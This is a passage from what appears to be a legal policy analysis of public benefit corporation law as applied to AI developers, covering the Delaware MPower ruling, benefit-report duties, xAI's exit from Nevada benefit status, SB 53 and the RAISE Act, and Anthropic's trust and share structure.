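Cook reasoned that the reasonableness standard requires PBC directors to inform themselves about each interest they balance. To weigh the stockholders' interests, MPower's committee would have needed to know what the shares were worth and what other financing was available. It might also have asked what would happen to current borrowers if the company ran out of cash, and whether owners with seven board seats would keep lending to international students. The plaintiffs attacked only the search for a better price. When they later argued in a brief that the committee had not balanced anything, Cook replied that they could not add to their complaint that way and had offered no specific facts.

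His wording appears to require a plaintiff to allege that directors failed to inform themselves about any of the three interests. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reads it that way. Morrison Foerster points out the strange consequence that a director could defend herself by showing she had considered just one of the three. An AI developer's board could then study the revenue from a new model, ignore the safety evaluation and still count as informed.

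This would be hard to reconcile with a duty to balance, since directors cannot weigh an interest they know nothing about. A later judge could avoid the result fairly easily, because Cook was discussing a standard he had not decided to apply, and the complaint in front of him did not address two of the interests at all.

The remaining condition concerns sound judgment. Cook equated it with the test for waste, which an older Delaware decision had defined in nearly the same words. A company wastes its assets only if it gets essentially nothing for what it gives up, and MPower got a loan it badly needed.

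This test works better for disputes about money than for disputes about a mission. A developer that sells access to a dangerous model gets paid for it, so the sale is not waste, however much harm follows. But the statute does not mention what the company receives, so a plaintiff could argue that no sensible person would approve a profitable release that was likely to kill people. She would have to persuade a judge to read the condition more broadly than Cook did.

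Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, conclude, like Alexander, that the safe harbor works as a business judgment rule written into the statute. The plaintiffs would probably have lost even if MPower had been an ordinary corporation. Cook wrote that he would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the directors on two other grounds, both available to any Delaware company. One was section 144, which since 2025 has protected certain deals that a disinterested committee approves in good faith and without gross negligence. The other was the usual charter clause on damages, which MPower had adopted.

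### The claim against the lenders

The plaintiffs also sued Tilden Park and King Street for aiding and abetting the committee. In Delaware, someone who knowingly takes part in a director's breach of duty can owe damages, but only if there was a breach. The safe harbor "deemed" the committee to have satisfied its duties, so there was no breach for the funds to assist, and Cook dismissed this claim too.

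The PBC safe harbor protects both a director and an outsider who aided the director's decision. Other protections for directors do not necessarily cover the outsider. The usual charter clause only stops stockholders from collecting damages from a director. The director's conduct is still a breach, so a plaintiff may be able to recover from an outsider who helped bring it about. Under the safe harbor, by contrast, if a large investor pressed an AI developer's board to cut safety testing and the board's decision qualified for protection, stockholders could not sue the investor for aiding a breach.

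They might have a claim based on the investor's own duties, because Delaware law imposes duties on a stockholder who controls a company and the safe harbor covers only directors. Glover and Korn (2026) point out in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* that Cook did not consider whether the funds controlled MPower, and that a complaint based on this theory might have been harder to dismiss.

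### Inspecting the company's records

Cook twice criticized the plaintiffs for not asking to see MPower's records before they sued. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders, however few shares they own, inspect certain books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The plaintiffs said they lacked the evidence to show that the committee had not balanced the three interests. Cook said this excuse "rings hollow" because they had never used Section 220 to seek that evidence.

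According to Morrison Foerster, a company generally has to produce board minutes in response to such a request. If MPower's minutes had covered the share price at length and never mentioned students, the plaintiffs could have alleged specifically that the committee ignored the mission. This might not have won the case, but it would have answered Cook's objection that they were only speculating.

However, Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect some corporate records in 2025, and the state's supreme court upheld the change in February 2026 (Montgomery, 2026, *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework*). A company might also object that a stockholder below the ownership threshold has no use for evidence about a duty she cannot enforce. She could reply that she intends to find other stockholders to join her.

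Boards are also likely to prepare for stockholders to inspect their records. On the day of the ruling, the law firm Wachtell Lipton advised PBC directors to keep a clear record that they had considered the relevant interests, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026). Several other firms gave similar advice. Some boards will discuss the mission more seriously because they know that stockholders may read the minutes. Others may have a lawyer add a paragraph on each interest, which would make a neglected mission harder to detect. Glover and Korn warn that formal references will not be enough and that the quality of the discussion will matter, but a plaintiff with only the minutes may struggle to tell whether a serious discussion took place.

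### Questions for a later case

Cook suggested that a modified test, which he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might apply when a PBC changes hands. A court would ask whether the directors' balancing was outside the range of reasonableness, so it could examine the balance itself and not only how the directors reached it. Cook did not adopt the test, though he said the plaintiffs' claims would almost certainly have failed under it.

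Even if a later court adopts the test, Glover and Korn think the safe harbor could still defeat a suit. Enhanced scrutiny would then matter mainly when a director had a conflict of interest, or if courts used it to decide what "informed" means. Cook also cites a 2014 article by Alexander and others with a narrower version, in which a court would check whether directors got enough total value from a sale but defer to them on how to divide it between stockholders and the public. All these versions concern changes of control. Releasing an AI model involves no such change, so a court would probably review that decision under the business judgment rule, and plaintiffs would have to allege gross negligence to show that the board was uninformed.

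Section 365(c) shields directors from damages for a failure to balance only if there is no conflict of interest, but it does not specify whose conflict counts. If only the conflicts of the directors who made the decision count, a board with conflicted members can keep the protection by giving the decision to a committee without conflicts. If the whole board counts, one conflicted director could remove that protection. Cook leaned toward protecting the committee on either reading, since a director does not have a conflict merely because a party to the deal appointed him. He left the question open because the defendants had not raised it.

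The Delaware Supreme Court could still disagree. Glover and Korn noted on 3 August that the ruling might be appealed, but Greco and Guarnera, writing on 27 August, and Sidley, writing in September, mention no appeal. Delaware normally allows 30 days to appeal from a final judgment, so the dismissal is probably final, though the lack of any mention in two law firms' notes is weak evidence. Cook dismissed the claims with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot file an improved version of the same complaint.

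### The students' interests

Nobody in the case argued for the students MPower serves. Morrison Foerster found that the complaint used the words "public benefit" only once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. One of the plaintiffs, the Educational Testing Service, is a nonprofit known for the English tests that many foreign students take, but the complaint did not allege any harm to students. The students had no standing to enforce the balancing duty.

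It is unclear which side students should have supported. If MPower had run out of cash, it might have stopped lending, so a student waiting for a loan could have welcomed the rescue. But the new owners might have used their control to favor more profitable borrowers. Cook had no reason to find out. The directors won without having to show that they had balanced competing interests as the law requires, because the plaintiffs had not properly alleged that they failed to do so.

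Stockholders who cared about the mission could bring a better case than the MPower plaintiffs, who never alleged a specific failure to become informed. If a group with $2 million in Anthropic shares inspected the minutes and found that the board had approved a model without asking for the results of its safety tests, it could allege such a failure. It would still have to argue that the failure amounted to gross negligence, and that ignorance of one interest is enough to lose the safe harbor.

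It would also need to act quickly. MPower's stockholders sued in August 2025, about four months after the deal, and the court refused to speed up the case. Under the agreement, the funds' debt was due to convert into shares by the end of that year. The plaintiffs dropped their request for an injunction at the hearing in April 2026, and Cook ruled in July, almost a year after they filed. A suit on that schedule could not stop an AI developer from releasing a model that was nearly ready when the stockholders sued.

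## Public benefit reports: the model act, Nevada and xAI

Unlike Delaware, most states with benefit corporation laws require companies to publish a report on their mission. The requirement comes from the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, a draft statute for states to copy. According to B Lab's *Benefit Corporations*, B Lab developed the model act but does not oversee the companies that use it.

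A public report could help people who have no standing to sue. Connor (2023), in *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation*, argues that such a report helps consumers decide where to spend their money and where to work. A journalist could use one to question a company, and a small stockholder could use one to persuade larger stockholders to act. These uses depend on companies publishing reports that contain information a reader can check.

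### What the model act requires

Under the model act, every benefit corporation must pursue a "general public benefit", meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. It may add specific benefits of its own. According to Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*, the company's annual report must describe how it pursued these benefits, how far it succeeded and what hindered it. The report must also assess the company's overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard, which is an outside body's method for scoring companies.

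The company must send the report to its shareholders within 120 days of the end of its financial year, or with any other annual report it sends them before then. It must also post the report on its website and file a copy with the state, although most states dropped the filing requirement. The public copies may leave out directors' pay and "financial or proprietary information". An AI developer could try to use this exception to withhold its safety test results.

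A company can score itself against a third-party standard, such as B Lab's free one, and publish the result without anyone checking it. The Decoder's article on xAI's legal form incorrectly reported that Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's compliance every year. The statute, Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, requires only that the company use an outsider's method and expressly does not require an audit or certification.

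Under Nevada's statute, the body that develops an acceptable standard must have no material financial relationship with the company, allow at least 30 days for public comment, and publish its criteria and the weight given to each. But the statute does not make any official responsible for checking whether a company's standard qualifies. Murray found similar gaps in other states, and found one company that had named a person, John Franco, as its third-party standard.

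The standard must also cover a company's effects on its workers, customers, community and environment. An AI developer could score well on parental leave and clean energy while selling a model that helps people write malicious software. A standard that covered only AI safety, such as the Future of Life Institute's grades, would probably not qualify in Nevada because the assessment must be comprehensive. The company would have to discuss safety in the narrative part of the report, where no outside standard applies.

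The model act also provides for a benefit director, a board member who states each year whether the company has complied with its duties. This makes one named person answerable for the judgment, although she sits on the board she is judging. Nevada's law has no benefit director and instead requires the whole board to state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its public benefit, and to describe any failure.

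### The benefit enforcement proceeding

Section 305 of the model act, which Penn State's *B Lab Statutory Model* reproduces, allows only one kind of lawsuit, called a benefit enforcement proceeding, for claims that a company failed to pursue its public benefit or violated a duty under the act. The section also bars money damages from the company for failing to create that benefit. A plaintiff who wins can therefore expect a court order and perhaps legal costs.

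A company's shareholders, its directors and anyone who owns at least 5% of its parent company can bring such a proceeding. The model act requires shareholders to own at least 2% of the company, but Murray counted only eight states with that minimum in 2015. In states without one, a single share could be enough. Directors must consider the interests of workers, customers and the community, but the model act gives none of these groups a right to sue if directors fail to do so.

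Nevada adopted the 2% minimum but measures it by class or series of shares, so an investor who owns 2% of a small series can qualify with much less than 2% of the company. Nevada also allows more people to sue than Delaware does. A director can sue without owning any stock, which would help a director who had lost a board vote on releasing a dangerous model. A company's charter or bylaws can also authorize anyone else to sue, so founders could give that right to an AI safety nonprofit. Delaware's current wording seems to prevent this, because it requires plaintiffs to own shares.

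Murray expects the ban on damages to limit both the number and the effect of suits to enforce these rights, because lawyers who work for a share of the damages would earn nothing. Nevada partly offsets this by letting a court award the plaintiff's expenses if the company violated the law without justification. But the plaintiff would still have to pay her lawyers upfront, and could recover the money only if she won.

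### Penalties for missing reports

Most states set no specific penalty for failing to report, but Minnesota does (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Annual Benefit Report*, 2025). A PBC must file its report with the secretary of state before 1 April each year. If it misses the deadline, the secretary of state must revoke its PBC status. The company can recover the status within 30 days by filing the report and paying $500. Otherwise it must remove the PBC designation from its name, or its legal existence ends automatically 30 days after the revocation.

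This is a serious threat to a business that values the label. But a company that no longer wants its mission could stop filing, change its name and carry on as an ordinary corporation. Murray points out that it would avoid the shareholder vote normally required to give up benefit corporation status. Minnesota tries to discourage this by letting shareholders demand the fair value of their shares if the company failed to file on purpose, but Murray thinks intent would be very hard to prove.

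He prefers fines, followed by dissolution if the company still does not report. New Hampshire already provides for dissolution by the secretary of state. But officials would be reluctant to dissolve an AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars over a missing report, just as they would be reluctant to use Delaware's power to revoke its charter. A fine that increased each month would be more credible, and it would leave the company's duty to its mission in place.

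### How many companies report

In July 2014, Murray looked for reports from 123 benefit corporations in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia, all formed by the end of 2012. Twenty-three had closed, merged or become inactive, which left 100. He found websites for 76 of them and searched every page. He contacted the other 24, which had to give a copy of their report to anyone who asked. He approached them all within a week so that they could not warn each other and produce reports in a hurry.

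He had expected between 30% and 60% to comply, but only eight companies had a report. Two of the companies without websites replied, and both admitted they had not produced a report. Leaving out the 22 that did not reply would raise the compliance rate only to about 10%. A representative of one company told him it had no report because it was still "in pilot mode without revenue", although the law made no exception for that.

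| State | Active companies | Companies with a report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 72 | 5 |
| New York | 16 | 3 |
| Virginia | 8 | 0 |
| Hawaii | 4 | 0 |

None of the four states required companies to file their reports with the state or set a specific penalty for failing to report. Murray also suggests that many owners did not know the rules or could not afford to follow them. Those explanations fit small businesses in the first years of a new law, and larger companies such as the clothing maker Patagonia did report. They would not apply to an AI developer with a legal department, so Murray's 8% compliance rate is a poor estimate for such developers.

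The problem lasted beyond those early years. In *Benefit Corporations*, Wilburn and Wilburn (2019) examined 1,530 companies identified by B Lab and the state of Minnesota. Most had no published report, and many had no website. The companies with excellent reports had either focused on social responsibility before they became benefit corporations or held B Corp certification. The study appears to be the newest broad count, so there is little evidence on whether compliance has improved since.

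In a newer study of report quality, *Mandatory ambiguity*, Lucas, Scheve and Gehman (2026) collected every report that Minnesota benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024. They developed a scale with five dimensions and used a language model to score each report. They found that B Lab certification made reports longer and better. Their data cannot show how many companies failed to report, and even a high compliance rate would partly reflect Minnesota's penalty, which removes non-filing companies from the group.

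Connor, whose organization promotes self-regulation by industry, treats an earlier version of this research as evidence for private certification. But he also describes Minnesota as the only state that effectively enforces reporting. The certifier may have improved the reports, but the state's deadline and penalty gave companies a reason to file them. The state also makes the reports easy to find by linking to them in the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Public Benefit Corporation Annual Reports 2025* (2025).

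### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

xAI incorporated in Nevada in March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute dates its benefit corporation status from April. The company's stated purpose closely matched the general public benefit that Nevada requires of every benefit corporation. It therefore added nothing to the legal minimum. Nevada also lets a company name a specific benefit and commit its directors to giving it priority, which would give a court something firmer to apply.

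Nevada law required xAI to send its shareholders a report each year and post it on its website. If the company's financial year matched the calendar year, its first report was due by 29 April 2024. It should have covered the period in which xAI introduced its chatbot, Grok. No published report is known. xAI may have sent a report only to its shareholders, but that would not have met the duty to post it online.

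xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by 9 May 2024, ten days after the likely deadline for its first report. The timing could be a coincidence, and xAI may not have owed a report yet if it used a different financial year.

A Nevada benefit corporation can give up that status only if two-thirds of the outstanding shares of every class and series approve, including shares that normally carry no vote. Delaware requires only a majority of the voting stock. If Anthropic were a Nevada company and its non-voting stock formed a separate class, holders of just over a third of that class could block an exit. But xAI evidently met Nevada's threshold. A high threshold offers little protection when a founder and a few sympathetic investors hold most of the shares. An investor with a veto might also use it to get better financial terms instead of protecting the mission.

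The vote also helps explain why nobody enforced the reporting duty. According to Murray, Nevada appeared to be the only state whose law expressly allowed a benefit enforcement proceeding over a missing report. But the people who could bring one were mostly directors and larger shareholders, and holders of at least two-thirds of every class had just agreed to give up the mission. If a dissenting shareholder had sued over the missing report after the exit, xAI could have answered that the law no longer applied, because a company that gives up the status ceases "to be subject to this chapter".

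A Nevada company that gives up benefit corporation status must amend its charter, but the state's benefit corporation law does not otherwise require it to announce the change. In May 2025, a year after xAI gave up the status, Fortune (2025) still described it as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology discovered the change, and the broadcaster CNBC reported it in August 2025. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, CNBC found that xAI had ended its status while its founder, Elon Musk, was in a legal dispute with OpenAI.

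A duty to file reports with the state could have exposed the problem much sooner. If Nevada had kept a public list like Minnesota's, anyone checking it in the summer of 2024 would have seen whether xAI had filed a report. The duty would not have stopped the company from leaving, but employees, customers and prospective investors could have asked about its mission before another year had passed.

### A vague report and a measurable one

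Even a company that reports on time may reveal very little. Suppose a Delaware PBC called Larkfield develops AI models, and its charter commits it to "safe AI that benefits humanity". It has to describe its progress in 2026 and 2027 under the four headings of Delaware's benefit statement. It could write either of these versions:

| Heading | Vague version | Measurable version |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | We aim to build safe AI and share its benefits widely. | By 31 December 2027, our newest model will give useful answers to fewer than 1% of prohibited biology requests. Outside testers will have at least 30 days with each major model before release. At least 200 public health laboratories will have free access. |
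| Standards | We use rigorous evaluations and listen to our stakeholders. | An outside laboratory scores answers to 2,000 requests that it keeps secret from our staff. We record when testing begins and when we release each model. We count laboratories that used the model in the last three months of 2027. |
| Facts | We ran thousands of tests, and our latest model is our safest yet. | Our March 2026 model gave 62 useful answers (3.1%), and our October 2027 model gave 28 (1.4%). Outside testers had 41 days with the first and nine days with the second. 214 laboratories used the model. |
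| Assessment | We are proud of our progress and remain committed to our mission. | We met the laboratory target but missed both safety targets. The board shortened the October tests because a competitor was about to release a similar model. |

A reader of the vague version can check only whether Larkfield wrote something under each heading. "Our safest yet" could be true of a very dangerous model if the earlier ones were worse. Delaware law requires objective facts based on the board's standards, so the third entry might not comply, but a court would first have to decide what a "rigorous" evaluation meant.

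A reader of the measurable version can calculate that 28 useful answers out of 2,000 is above the 1% limit. She can compare Larkfield's dates with its public announcements and ask the testers whether they had nine days. She can also check whether the company's next statement keeps the 1% limit. If Larkfield replaced the test, she could ask for the new model's score on the old test.

The figures do not show how dangerous the 28 answers were, or whether users could get more by disguising their requests. Larkfield also chose its own targets, so a reader needs some expertise, or an expert's help, to judge whether 1% is a demanding limit.

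The measurable version could help stockholders decide whether to inspect the board's records. It shows that the directors shortened a safety test for commercial reasons, and the minutes might show whether they asked about the risks. But the missed targets would not prove a breach of the balancing duty. If disinterested directors had studied the likely effects of a shorter test before they approved it, the safe harbor would probably protect them.

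Larkfield's lawyers would probably recommend the vague version. If the company is listed, a false test result could support a claim that it misled investors, while courts often treat a phrase such as "our safest yet" as too vague for investors to rely on. The measurable version also gives critics and competitors more to use against the company. Even a company that intends to be honest has reasons to say little unless the law requires more.

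*What Sustainability Disclosures Actually Disclose* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) offers some support for specific requirements. It describes companies moving quickly on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to publish a sustainability report or adopt a named framework. A rule requiring "meaningful information about safety" would leave more room for evasion than one requiring a numerical test result and the test date.

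The Vermont General Assembly's *Annual benefit report* statute partly does this already by requiring a company to state its specific goals or outcomes for the period. Murray suggests that each company, or the body whose standard it uses, choose at least a few quantifiable items and keep them for perhaps five years. This would reveal trends, and a shared standard would let readers compare companies. Five years is a long time in AI, though, because a test that is hard for one generation of models may be trivial for the next. A developer could change tests more often if it had to report results from both the old and new tests in the year of the change.

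### Safety disclosures under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Two state laws require AI developers to disclose safety information whether or not they are PBCs. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

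When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of those risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the company's own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

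These laws improve on benefit reports as a source of safety information. Larkfield would have to publish risk assessments for its October model at release, instead of waiting for its next benefit statement. A public official could act against it without owning any stock. Larkfield would remain subject to both laws even if it ended its PBC status, as xAI did in Nevada. Because California can penalize a developer for departing from its own framework, a promise in that framework carries more legal weight than an objective in a Delaware benefit statement.

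The developer still writes the framework and can change it, although California requires it to publish and justify a material change within 30 days. It can also redact the published documents to protect trade secrets and prevent security risks. A $1 million penalty is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though the publicity from a state lawsuit could do it more harm.

Neither law requires a company to report whether its directors balanced profit against its mission. Larkfield could comply with both and still end free access for public health laboratories, because that decision creates no catastrophic risk. It could also publish an accurate assessment of a dangerous model without explaining why the board thought the release was worth the danger. A useful benefit report could refer readers to the safety disclosures for technical results and concentrate on what the board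 knew when it made its decision, what alternatives it considered and how much money it was prepared to give up.

### Publicity, audits and penalties

The main objection to benefit reports is that companies will use them as advertising. A developer can describe its medical projects at length and mention a failed safety test in one sentence, or choose only goals that it expects to meet. The report may increase public trust without making the company safer. Murray also cites the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that lawmakers exaggerate the benefits of mandatory disclosure and underestimate its drawbacks, such as drawing attention away from better regulation.

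Supporters of stronger reporting answer that the law can require an independent check and punish companies that mislead. France requires independent verification for companies with a similar status. In *Benefit Corporations*, Rocca, Veneziani and colleagues (2025) surveyed 118 Italian companies that had become benefit corporations. They recommend standard rules, inspections and penalties to prevent "benefit washing", in which a company uses the status to appear more responsible than it is.

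The evidence on outside checks is mixed. Lucas and colleagues found that certification improved reports in Minnesota, but *Sustainable but Not Accountable* (Riso, 2025) found low-quality disclosures among Italian benefit corporations and only a limited effect from certification and other controls. The two studies used different measures in different legal systems, so they do not directly contradict each other. To certify a company, B Lab judges its general social and environmental performance rather than auditing a particular report, so a certified company could still publish a misleading safety test result.

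An audit of Larkfield's report would need to be more specific. The auditor would need access to the model, the original test results and the board's records, and enough technical knowledge to notice whether the company had tested a safer version than the one it released. Letting the company choose and pay its own auditor would also be risky. Murray compares the providers of third-party standards to the credit rating agencies that failed to warn investors before the 2008 financial crisis, and the risk here is similar. A public body could instead choose the auditor and charge the company for the work.

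With that access, an auditor could confirm that the October model gave 28 useful answers and that outside testers had only nine days. She could also report that the company had left an earlier, worse result out of its statement, and a regulator could fine the company for the omission. She could not determine whether the board should have released the model anyway.

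## Anthropic: a trust and founders' shares in place of outside enforcement

Anthropic tries to protect its mission mainly by controlling who chooses its directors. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders hold a majority of the votes on most other stockholder matters. These arrangements limit what investors can make the company do, but they don't give the public a way to enforce the mission.

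### Five classes of stock

Anthropic calls its governance "novel" on the cover of the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026. The cover restates the balancing duty and describes five classes of common stock, which separate voting rights from the right to a share of the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
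| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The seven co-founders hold the only Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. Each has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they split evenly, the share votes in proportion to everyone else's votes, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). For example, if one founder left and the remaining six divided three against three over a merger, the other stockholders would decide it.

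The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, so the founders' stake is roughly 13% of the company. The votes from these shares add to the 50.1%, probably giving the founders more than 55% of the vote in total.

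The Class F share lasts until about three years after the number of co-founders at the company falls below three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*. The board will then split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow down anyone trying to take over the seats that stockholders elect.

Anthropic added this share late. A lawyer writing in The Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. He contrasts Anthropic with the internet company Cloudflare, whose founders are in court in Delaware because they tried to add similar control seven years after listing. People who bought Anthropic's stock in the offering knew about the founders' votes beforehand, so they would find it harder to complain.

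### How the trust could stop a decision

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. It is meant to have five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs it. The trustees have power over the board, but they do not run the company and, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, they cannot dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

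If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered too dangerous, they could ask the directors they elected to stop it. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others, and the new majority could halt the release or replace Amodei. The co-founders could not block this with the Class F share, because it carries no vote on the trust's directors.

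This is a stronger remedy than a lawsuit. The trustees would not have to prove that the board had breached a duty or get past the safe harbor. They could also act in days, whereas the MPower case took almost a year. But they can act only on what they know, and they must be willing to confront the people who run the company.

### Who can overrule the trust

Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzed the prospectus in his newsletter thezvi, writes that the co-founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. The employees' share of this power comes from their Class E votes, which he says depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity.

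That rule has some logic, because an employee who has pledged most of her shares gains less from a profitable but risky release than one who has kept them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the co-founders have made a similar commitment, to give away 80% of their equity. But a donor may still want a high share price for her charity's sake, and an employee donor works for the managers whose decision the trustees would be trying to stop.

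In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him five days later under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and employees who held equity. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that this could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Anthropic's present structure does weaken pressure from investors, who have few votes, but it strengthens pressure from employees, because those who side with the founders against the trust can now use a formal vote.

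Outside investors cannot win an ordinary stockholder vote on their own, because the Class A shares carry only 49.9% of the vote. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter let stockholders change the trust's powers if their votes met certain thresholds, so the trust has never been entirely independent of the company's owners.

Giving up PBC status normally takes a proposal from the board as well as the majority vote of the stock. Unless the charter changes these rules, the directors elected by the trust can keep Anthropic a PBC by refusing to propose the change, and the co-founders can do so by voting it down. If both groups want to give up the status, no other stockholder can stop them.

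Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone not committed to the mission obtains the Class T stock. Even then, directors would have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This safeguard adds little if those provisions only repeat the balancing duty, which the safe harbor makes easy to satisfy.

### Who can sue

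Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue a trustee for misusing the funds. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic describing its trust as a "purpose trust". A purpose trust serves a goal instead of particular people, so somebody else needs the right to enforce it. Anthropic has said that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough share of its equity for long enough.

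It is doubtful that either the company or its stockholders would protect the mission. The company acts through its board, so directors would have to sue the trustees who can remove most of them. Stockholders have much more reason to sue trustees who cost them money by blocking a product than trustees who do nothing while the company makes money by neglecting safety.

A member of the public almost certainly cannot enforce the trust. Anthropic's purpose is to benefit humanity, but this does not make every person a beneficiary with a right to sue. The trustees' duty is to the trust's purpose. Attorneys general can enforce charitable trusts, but a court would probably not treat this trust as a charity, because it exists to help the company balance its goals, which include returns to stockholders.

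The trust probably cannot sue over the balancing duty either, because it owns a single share with no economic rights, which is far below the ownership threshold. Each co-founder owns Class A shares worth about $20 billion at the offering price, so the founders could sue the directors for neglecting the mission, while the trust, which Anthropic created to protect that mission, apparently could not. This matters little while the trust can replace most of the board, but it would matter a great deal if the founders and employees had just taken that power away.

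### What changed when Anthropic listed

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, a day after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, declared the registration effective. The company priced the shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

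The listing lowered the ownership threshold for suits over the balancing duty to $2 million. As a listed company, Anthropic must also file audited annual accounts and interim reports, and announce certain events, including a charter change or a director's departure, usually within four business days. Before a stockholder vote, it must publish an explanation of the proposal.

These rules would have exposed xAI's exit from benefit corporation status, which the press missed for more than a year. If Anthropic's board and founders decided to give up that status too, investors and journalists would find out before the change took effect. They could not vote it down, but customers could complain, employees could resign and the trustees would have to explain themselves.

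Federal disclosure rules do not fill the gap in Delaware's reporting requirement, however. They require a listed company to report its revenue and main business risks, but no general rule requires a PBC to report progress on its mission. Anthropic incorporated in 2021, so it should have given its stockholders at least two benefit statements before it listed, but it does not appear to have published any.

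Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee the choice of board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the directors. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating and governance committee. The trust's power, which was meant to keep the board independent, has thus helped a senior manager influence who joins it. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

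### Securities law as indirect enforcement

Securities law lets investors recover money when a company misleads them. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contained a false statement about something important to investors. They do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors usually sue under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, and must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their loss. The SEC can also bring cases itself.

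Suppose Anthropic's prospectus falsely claimed that the company had tested all its models for their ability to help make biological weapons, and the shares fell to $73 after the truth came out. An investor who had paid $83 and sued at that lower price could claim up to $10 a share, unless Anthropic showed that something else had caused the fall. If buyers of all 980 million shares in the offering had valid claims, the total would be about $9.8 billion.

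By comparison, directors who neglect the balancing duty will usually owe no damages. Securities law therefore gives Anthropic a much stronger financial reason to describe its safety work accurately than PBC law gives it to do that work. Having to report accurately can also encourage the work itself, because a company that has promised investors it will run a safety test may run it rather than admit that it did not.

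But the investors' claim depends on the share price. If the shares had stayed at $97 after the truth came out, people who bought at $83 would have had no loss to recover, even if the untested model had helped someone kill people. Any damages would go to investors, so the victims would need a different claim, such as negligence.

A company can also neglect its mission without deceiving investors. Anthropic could, for example, openly announce that it would shorten its safety tests to keep up with a competitor. Saying nothing may also be lawful. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. To violate that part of the rule, an omission must make something the company did say misleading.

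Anthropic's warnings to investors protect it further. "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," the company writes in a passage the Los Angeles Times quotes. It warns that pursuing its public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon business opportunities, and that its decisions may conflict with its short-, medium- or long-term financial interests. It also warns that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Investors who lose money because Anthropic held back a model, or because a model caused a disaster, will struggle to claim that the company hid the possibility.

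These disclosures to investors are sensible, but they mean that a prospectus can be truthful under almost any balance between profit and safety. As a public enforcer, the SEC can punish Anthropic for lying about its mission, but it has no power to make Anthropic pursue that mission.

### Is insulation from investors enough?

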